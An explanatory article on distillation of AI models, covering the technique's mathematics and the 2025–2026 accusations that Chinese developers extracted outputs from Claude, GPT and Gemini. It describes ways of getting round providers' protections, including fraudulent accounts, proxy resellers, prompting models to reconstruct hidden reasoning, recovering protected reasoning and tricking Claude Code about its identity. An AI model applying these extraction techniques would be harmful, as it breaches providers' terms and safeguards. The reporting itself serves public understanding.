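# Distillation of Frontier AI Models by Smaller Developers

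## How one model is trained on another's answers

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller or weaker, and its developer hopes to give it some of the teacher's ability for a fraction of what the teacher cost. AI companies constantly distill their own models. The technique became a political subject because developers also use it on models that belong to someone else. Since January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies with some of the most capable systems, have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs without permission.

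Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. The best predictions came from very large networks, or from averaging the predictions of many networks, but both were too slow and expensive to serve to large numbers of users. So they looked for a way to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one.

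"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" starts from the observation that an image classifier gives a probability for every class on its list, and that the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative. Shown a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, yet one far larger than it gives "carrot". A student trained on all these probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

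The trouble is that a good classifier is so confident that these small probabilities barely affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore softened them. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, z for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. With some invented logits for the BMW photograph, the effect looks like this:

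| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

Now take two students, one with exactly the teacher's logits and one with truck and carrot swapped. Ordinary training uses the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class as its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small), and by that measure both students score about 0.02. The label cannot tell them apart. Measured against the teacher's softened probabilities, the matching student has a loss of 0.83 and the swapped one 0.99, so training pushes the swapped student towards the teacher's ranking. The full recipe combines both losses:

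L = w · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−log q_correct)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The sum, or soft part, uses both at the high temperature, while the last term uses the student's at T = 1. The weight w sets the balance between them, and the soft part should generally get most of the weight. Gradients from the soft part shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps a change of temperature from upsetting that balance.

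On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small one trained the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about threes only from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set.

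### Language models, and why the API changes the method

A large language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Developers train such a model in two phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model acquires its general ability by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer at the centre of the first accusations, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and conduct in shorter stages. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example prompts paired with good answers,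 and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a score determines which kinds become more likely.

Some developers publish their models' finished parameters, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their leading models closed and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

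A developer who runs an open-weight teacher on its own machines can read the whole probability distribution at every token. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call this white-box distillation. A closed model's API returns text, so it allows only black-box distillation. Even with the probabilities, the two models' distributions often would not line up, because models often split text into different tokens. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the 2015 sense is impossible through these APIs, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data.

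The remaining method goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a paper on shrinking translation models. Kim and Rush first applied the 2015 loss to language by summing it over every position in a sentence and every word in the vocabulary, which requires the teacher's probabilities. They then tried to match the teacher on whole sentences. In principle this means summing over every sentence the teacher could write, but there are exponentially many, so they replaced the sum with the one sentence that a search procedure picked as the teacher's best. The resulting method is to train a teacher, have it translate the training set, and train the student on those translations as if they were correct.

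They admitted that this looked like a poor approximation. The chosen sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. It worked anyway. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. Kim and Rush owned their teacher and could have used its probabilities, but their student needed only its sentences, and sentences are what an API sells. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from proprietary models, still treats this as the dominant approach, and writes the loss as

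L(θ) = −E [ log q_θ(y | x) ]

where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's written answer and q_θ is the student's probability of producing that answer. Only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.

In the BMW example, a developer who distills from text alone gets back only the word "BMW". The answer "carrot" would turn up about three times in ten thousand, so the developer would have to ask the same question thousands of times to learn that it is possible. The method still works because language models write at length, and an answer of a thousand tokens provides a thousand small training examples of what to write next.

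A student trained to copy a teacher's text tends to pick up phrasing at the expense of substance. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned one student on GPT-5-Chat's answers and trained another with their own method. The fine-tuned student reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences, but an automatic grader scored it lower. Their method adds a second network that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers the network classifies as the teacher's. Like fine-tuning, this method needs only the teacher's text.

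### What a follower can take

Here, a leading lab is a company whose closed models are at or near the best available. A follower is a developer of any size, in any country, whose models trail those. Alibaba, for example, is a large company but still a follower. A follower with API access can collect four kinds of material: finished answers, reasoning traces, grades and tasks.

In the simplest case, the smaller developer sends prompts to the frontier model, stores its finished answers, and trains its own model on the pairs of prompts and answers. The answers may be essays, working programs, or records of the frontier model using software tools to complete a job.

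A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before its final answer. Models that write these traces are much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer straight away, and the traces give the student model the steps to learn from as well as the answer.

A strong model's grades are useful for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A program can check a sum or run code, but no program can check whether a legal memo is good. A strong model can mark the memo against a rubric, and the mark can serve as the reward. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), its public accusation against three Chinese companies, lists rubric-based grading among the things DeepSeek wanted from Claude, Anthropic's model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that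 this helps much, because outside graders are messy to use during reinforcement learning and the strongest models cost too much to consult on every attempt. A cheaper method is to have a strong model compare pairs of answers, then train a separate scoring model on the comparisons. DeepSeek did this for the helpfulness part of its R1 model, using its own V3 to make the comparisons and keeping 66,000 pairs to train the scoring model, which then did all the marking. A smaller developer could buy the comparisons from a closed model and do the rest itself.

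Tasks are the least obvious item. The follower asks the teacher for problems, preferably ones that come with a way to check the answer, and trains its own student by having it attempt them. The student may never see the teacher's solutions. According to Anthropic, some campaigns aimed to generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that a round of reinforcement learning requires. Lambert thinks that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of the process, which helps explain the appeal.

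### From prompts to a finished model

The smaller developer starts with a pretrained model, either its own or an open-weight one. Distillation through an API adds to the investment in pretraining and does not replace it.

The developer first chooses the prompts. To improve a model's physics, it needs physics problems varied enough that the student model does not just memorise one type. Lambert puts the datasets for this kind of fine-tuning at around a million prompts, but some projects use far fewer. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a project from November 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

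After collecting the answers, the follower filters them. It can remove solutions that reach the wrong result, code that fails its tests, duplicates and refusals. Filtering resembles research because it is hard to predict which answers will help the student. Lambert reports that a given teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

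Developers then fine-tune their model on the answers left after filtering, using the text-only loss given above. Increasingly, they also mix such data into "mid-training", a late phase of pretraining.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student learns mostly from its own attempts. In the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, the student writes 16 attempts at each question, and a checker scores them. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the student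 learns nothing from the question.

A teacher's answers get the student from never solving a kind of problem to solving it occasionally, after which it can improve through practice. Engineers call such material cold-start data. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, a company that itself distils from other models, considers this data useful but not essential, because a developer can instead have the student make many attempts and fine-tune it on the best ones, though this takes more computing. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, R1-Zero switched between languages mid-thought, and its output was hard to read. For the released R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning,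 used the resulting model to generate new fine-tuning data, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

The teacher's text cannot replace the student's own attempts in this last phase. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a teacher's output to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. The company instead has the student generate its own answers and the teacher grade every token. An API that returns only prose does not provide token-level grades, so this method works best for a developer that runs the teacher itself.

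### Why reasoning traces are worth more, and why providers hide them

If the answer to a competition problem is a three-digit number, a student model trained on the answer alone gets only a few tokens of signal and can learn little more than to guess. The reasoning trace that led to the answer can run to thousands of tokens and includes the false starts, the checks and the point where the model identifies a mistake. Guo and colleagues observe that solutions written by people tend to leave out this explicit reflection and verification, so textbooks are no substitute for traces. Smaller open models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning data from R1 were stronger than the ordinary chat versions of the same models. Lambert says such data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens.

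OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning traces since it released o1, its first reasoning model, showing users a summary written by the model instead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives several reasons. The company wanted to monitor the trace for signs of manipulation, which meant not training it to follow policy or be polite, and it did not want to show users such unpolished text. It also cited "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on its work, and it is hard to see what else it could mean. Google at first showed the traces of its Gemini models but later stopped, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, was describing concealment as typical practice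 in *Adversarial Distillation*.

Protected reasoning is reasoning that a provider hides or returns only in encrypted form. A follower can still ask the model to explain its work. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did this at scale, with prompts telling Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. The result is a reconstruction, which may not resemble the original reasoning.

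### What distillation is not

Distilling a model is different from copying its weights. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model and can run it right away. A distiller working through an API has no access to the weights. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) lists the teacher's training data, internal states and token probabilities as also unavailable. The same paper says that the goal is not exact reproduction. The student keeps its own architecture and what it learned in pretraining, and it resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of prompts the distiller sent.

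Distillation works the same way whether or not the teacher's owner permits it. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from one of its R1 models into V3. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as authorised distillation, along with training on an open model whose licence allows it. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their terms when the purpose is to build a competing model. Those who accuse others of unauthorised distillation prefer to call it a "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation", terms that presume wrongdoing.

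A model can also learn from another's output by accident, because the web pages used for pretraining include a lot of text written by chatbots. Guo and colleagues, giving DeepSeek's own account, say that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the company did not add any such answers on purpose. The contamination makes R1-Zero somewhat less impressive, because it was trained from the same pretrained model and so may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models before its supposedly unaided practice began. Accidental contamination is now hard for any developer to avoid. It differs from distillation in that nobody chose the prompts or sought a particular skill.

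Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives an example of a case that is hard to classify. A developer uses GPT to produce a first batch of data, trains a small model on it to turn PDFs into clean text, runs that model over a very large number of documents, and trains a new language model on the result. The small model is plainly a student of GPT. The new language model learns mostly from what people wrote in the documents, so calling it a copy of GPT would be an exaggeration, though GPT contributed indirectly to its training.

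A leading lab can decline to build a capability, keep it private, or sell it only with safeguards. Can developers who have not promised the same restraint still copy the capability from what the lab does sell?

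## The case that followers are copying the leading labs without permission

The leading labs say that followers are already copying their models without permission. OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, against DeepSeek, and by September 2026 Google, Anthropic and three American government agencies had also made accusations. The claims became far more specific over those twenty months. At first, the public had only the word of OpenAI and a few unnamed people. By the end, Anthropic was publishing exchange counts for five Chinese companies and describing what each had wanted from its models.

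### OpenAI against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported that it matched or beat leading American models on a range of tests, at a fraction of their cost. Investors responded by selling technology stocks, which lost almost $1 trillion in value in one day. According to the South China Morning Post, OpenAI told the Financial Times that week that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained both V3 and R1 on the outputs of GPT models. OpenAI declined to give further details, according to AIN (2025), a technology news site.

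Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) gave a fuller account. Its unnamed sources said that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The Decoder adds that the two companies blocked the accounts. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but he didn't describe any of it. OpenAI was more careful, saying that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more when it knew more.

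OpenAI published no account records, traffic volumes or sample prompts with the charge, and Data Center Dynamics pointed out at the time that it had offered no proof. Better records from OpenAI would still not have shown that R1 learned from GPT, because Microsoft could see people taking data out of an API but not what they did with it afterwards. Showing that link would take either DeepSeek's training data or a trace in R1 that could only have come from GPT.

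A year later, OpenAI put its accusation in writing in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions, including the use of third-party services that hid where requests came from. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, according to a passage quoted by The News.

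OpenAI was now accusing DeepSeek's employees, whereas Microsoft's researchers had only suspected people who might have some link to the company. OpenAI also thought DeepSeek was now collecting data for the next generation of R1, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models To Gain an Edge*. The memo is a new description of evidence that OpenAI still holds privately, although FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described it as new evidence.

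The same month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, which names no company behind them. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood said Google and xAI were among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation. But the attack on Gemini adds little to the case against any particular firm, because the sender is unnamed.

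### Anthropic's counts

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic. In a post on 23 February 2026, it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1%.

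Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The three firms therefore used proxy resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts they control, hiding the real user. Requests are hard to attribute because a reseller's accounts can carry traffic from many unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones.

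Anthropic nonetheless claims high confidence in all three attributions. It says the DeepSeek accounts sent identical, synchronized patterns of requests and shared payment methods, and that it traced request metadata to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and Anthropic was already watching that traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, whereas unrelated customers would probably have moved more gradually.

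The content of the requests also supports the accusation. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid such subjects. Few customers other than a Chinese chatbot developer would want them in bulk. Anthropic has not published its records, but if it has described them accurately, this is good evidence, and the links to named researchers are much harder to explain away than a shared internet address.

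In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to American senators about a larger case. Operators linked to Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), a summary on a security news site. Three months later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long report on the abuse of Claude by criminals, spies and others. In the last part, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distillation and raises its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

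The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the June figure was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. That would be about 2.2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it, and the published figures don't show which.

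For the other firms, Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It also counted over 3.4 million by Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 by the electronics maker Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. Comparing the totals is misleading because the periods differ so much in length. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average of about 860,000 is more than three times Moonshot's. In those two weeks, DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

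According to Anthropic, Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning along with its answers, then used the results to fine-tune its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover protected reasoning. Both also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The material that reached Anthropic included camera footage of one person's movements in Chengdu, from a user of Moonshot's Kimi, and working passwords for a Russian government database, from a DeepSeek user.

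Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data, without passing Claude's answers to the customers. Most of the traffic to Claude began as a free trial of one model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended the trial partly to gather such sessions. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy reseller, which sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect the exchanges. That is plausible, but the purpose could also have been to make money from reselling.

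The large exchange counts are not counts of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 151 million, if any, came from that work. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the division between firms is imprecise.

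Still, only an enormous error would undermine the case. Lambert estimates that a typical fine-tuning dataset has about a million prompts. If only 1% of Alibaba's exchanges had become training examples, its dataset would have been 50% larger than that.

### The American agencies and OpenAI's second accusation

The American government had been making the general accusation since at least April 2026, when a White House official described "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting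 billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic's list of seven companies includes all of these except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies list which American models several of the firms used and for what. StepFun, for example, used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the programming and tool use of its Step 4 model. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its own software development, and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. Such details suggest that someone had access to internal material or detailed logs, but the agencies don't explain how they know. They may have secret sources or be relying on what the American companies told them, in which case the advisory repeats the companies' evidence without confirming it.

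NSA, CISA and FBI also think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and they argue that distillation is the core of these firms' development work, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the number of tokens a firm collected is evidence of how much it wanted them, but little evidence of how much of its model's ability came from them. A distiller working through an API still has to start from a pretrained model.

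The last accusation, published on 30 September, again came from OpenAI. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the company said it had stopped an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern from more than 4,000 users, and on further investigation it found similar prompts from over 15,000 users. OpenAI had shut the campaign down by 28 July. It wasn't sure that a single actor was behind all the activity, but it attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

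OpenAI's numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's. It reported 16,000 requests from 4,000 users, about four each, and described them as attempts that didn't necessarily succeed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that the post also leaves out the success rate, the models involved and the share of users with links to Moonshot. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the post gives no technical grounds for blaming Moonshot either. When Johnson asked for more information, OpenAI refused "for security reasons".

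OpenAI's post is more useful as corroboration, because two rival companies looking at separate systems blamed the same firm for the same kind of extraction in the same summer. Outsiders had also shown that the extraction was possible. The Stack reported that eight researchers from seven institutions recovered hidden reasoning from leading models, and that their work suggested Moonshot may have found a way to do so too and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses the researchers had reported.

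The two attributions may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had published its account of Moonshot's methods three weeks before OpenAI's post, and American labs share information about distillers with one another. The researchers also ran their own tests in early July, according to Tom's Hardware, just when OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity, so a request that fits the pattern doesn't by itself identify a distiller.

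### The accusations side by side

| Accuser and date | Accused | Volume | Stated basis of attribution | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, January 2025, as told by Bloomberg | DeepSeek | "A large amount" of data | Microsoft's researchers saw accounts they thought might be linked to DeepSeek | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's memo, 12 February 2026, as told by The News | DeepSeek | No figure reported | Accounts associated with DeepSeek employees | The wording of the memo |
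| Google, February 2026, as told by Lawfare | No company named | 100,000 queries | None reported | Nothing about who sent the queries |
| Anthropic, 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges | Internet addresses, request data, infrastructure, some reports from other companies | MiniMax's product plans and release dates |
| Anthropic's letter, June 2026, as told by ThreatCluster | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges | None reported | The overlap with the September count |
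| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Over 151 million, 23 million, 12.1 million, 3.4 million and 400,000 exchanges for the first five; no count for SenseTime or MiniMax | "High confidence", from account networks and the content of requests | Researchers' finding that protected reasoning was recoverable |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens, millions of exchanges | Not explained | Whether the release dates fit |
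| OpenAI, 30 September 2026 | Individuals associated with Moonshot | 16,000 requests in two days; over 15,000 users in all | Not published | The weakness, which researchers reported separately |

The case depends mostly on Anthropic's two reports, which contain the only detailed counts by company and the only extended explanation of how an accuser identified the accused. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and publicly argues for tighter export controls on chips, so it has an interest in being believed. That interest is a reason to want to see the records behind the reports, but not to think Anthropic made them up.

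### What the accused firms have answered

DeepSeek's most specific reply is in its paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025. DeepSeek says there that any OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining data got in by accident. In exchanges with the journal's referees, DeepSeek's researchers also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's denial, in a September 2025 paper, answers OpenAI's January 2025 charge fairly directly, but it came too early to address Anthropic's claims about July 2026. Accidental contamination would also be an innocent explanation for any resemblance between DeepSeek's models and ChatGPT. But DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, so outsiders can check neither the denial nor the accusation. DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to reporters about either the January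 2025 allegations or OpenAI's memo.

According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI had already been seeing suspicious activity since the start of July, but it did not publicly blame people associated with Moonshot until the end of September.

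Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusation, according to the Reuters story in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's report includes no replies from any of the seven firms. Failing to respond to a reporter is not an admission, but it also leaves the traffic without another explanation from the company. Arguing that distillation is normal practice, and that the accusers do it too, is a different defence from denying that it happened.

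### Dates that do not fit

Release dates are among the few parts of the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory that anyone can check, and some of them don't fit its claims. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of the twelve models existed.

The claim could still hold if the agencies meant later versions of the models. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 without renaming them, releasing a new R1 in May 2025 and several more versions of V3, including V3.2 in December 2025. The table compares four of the listed teacher models with three of DeepSeek's releases.

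| Teacher | Released | First R1, January 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

Later versions solve part of the problem, since Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the updated R1 and all four teachers to V3.2. This reading also fits OpenAI's memo, which was about the next generation of R1.

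But the agencies' wording counts against it, because they describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which can only be the first version. They also say this collection ended in mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so either the period or the list is wrong whichever version they meant. The entry for MiniMax has a similar flaw. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax released an updated M2 in December.

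The most likely explanation is that someone combined a list of models DeepSeek had used over a longer period with the names of DeepSeek's best-known products. Such a drafting error wouldn't clear DeepSeek. The list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were both on sale in late 2024, when Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw the data leaving OpenAI's API. So the advisory is compatible with the original charge about R1. But it gives little support to the stronger claim that R1 was a copy of the best American reasoning models, because the list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model at the end of 2024.

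It is still a bad mistake for three security agencies to make in a public accusation. Readers have to take most of the advisory on trust, and one of the parts they can check contains errors.

### The five weeks between Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for about 18 of those days, so Moonshot could have sent it requests on about 19.

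According to Anthropic's figures, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day from May to July. At that rate, it could have collected 4.75 million exchanges in nineteen days if it had sent everything to Fable 5, or 475,000 if it had sent a tenth. Either amount is far more than the 10,750 examples that the Shanghai project used to train a Qwen model on translated o1 answers.

The harder constraint is the time Moonshot would have had to use the data before releasing K3. Pretraining a large model usually takes months, so K3 almost certainly had its general ability before Fable 5 was available to anyone. Fine-tuning is much quicker. On a tight schedule, Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers to a late round of post-training, or had Fable 5 grade K3's attempts, and then spent the remaining days on testing. This might have improved K3 noticeably at particular tasks, but Fable 5 can't have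 been the source of most of what K3 knows.

If that is what happened, the agencies' charge and Moonshot's denial could both be true. A company that used some of Fable 5's outputs at the end of training could still truthfully say that it didn't create the model by distillation. Moonshot would contradict the agencies only if it denied using any Claude outputs in K3, and the denial that Tom's Hardware reports is narrower.

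The bigger problem for the agencies is that Anthropic's report, published the same week, doesn't support their claim. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models, which rank below Fable. Only one case in the report involved Fable. In that case, a developer fitting Zhipu's description tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of its safeguards. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, the vast majority went to Opus. Anthropic has Fable 5's records, and it had good reason to mention a successful extraction by a competitor.

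The agencies could still be right. Anthropic selected the cases in its report and did not claim to list them all. Moonshot might also have bought transcripts of Fable 5 from a reseller, as SenseTime did with other Claude transcripts, in which case Anthropic's records would show only the reseller's traffic. Or Moonshot may have used Fable 5 to update K3 after its release. Without the agencies' evidence, it is impossible to tell whether one of these explanations is correct or the agencies simply made an error, but the dates in the DeepSeek entry make an error more plausible.

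OpenAI's July figures don't settle the matter either. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to help train K3, if OpenAI is right. But K3 was already public when the requests peaked on 24 and 25 July. Only the low-level activity in early July came before the release, and that was too late for anything except the last stages of training. OpenAI also hasn't said whether any of those requests worked.

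## The case that distillation is ordinary practice

On 9 September 2026, the day after the three American agencies published their advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson did not address the claims about particular firms individually. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry said that distillation is "a neutral technical means", that American companies use it too, and that Washington was "smearing an industry-wide practice as an act of attack". Some Western researchers and writers say much the same about the technique, and also have complaints about copyright, competition and the accusers' motives.

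### Everyone does it

Open distillation from commercial language models began to spread quickly in March 2023, when Stanford researchers released Alpaca. They started with 175 tasks written by people, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 similar tasks with answers, and fine-tuned a small version of Meta's LLaMA on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The researchers disclosed which OpenAI model they had used, published the data, and barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models.

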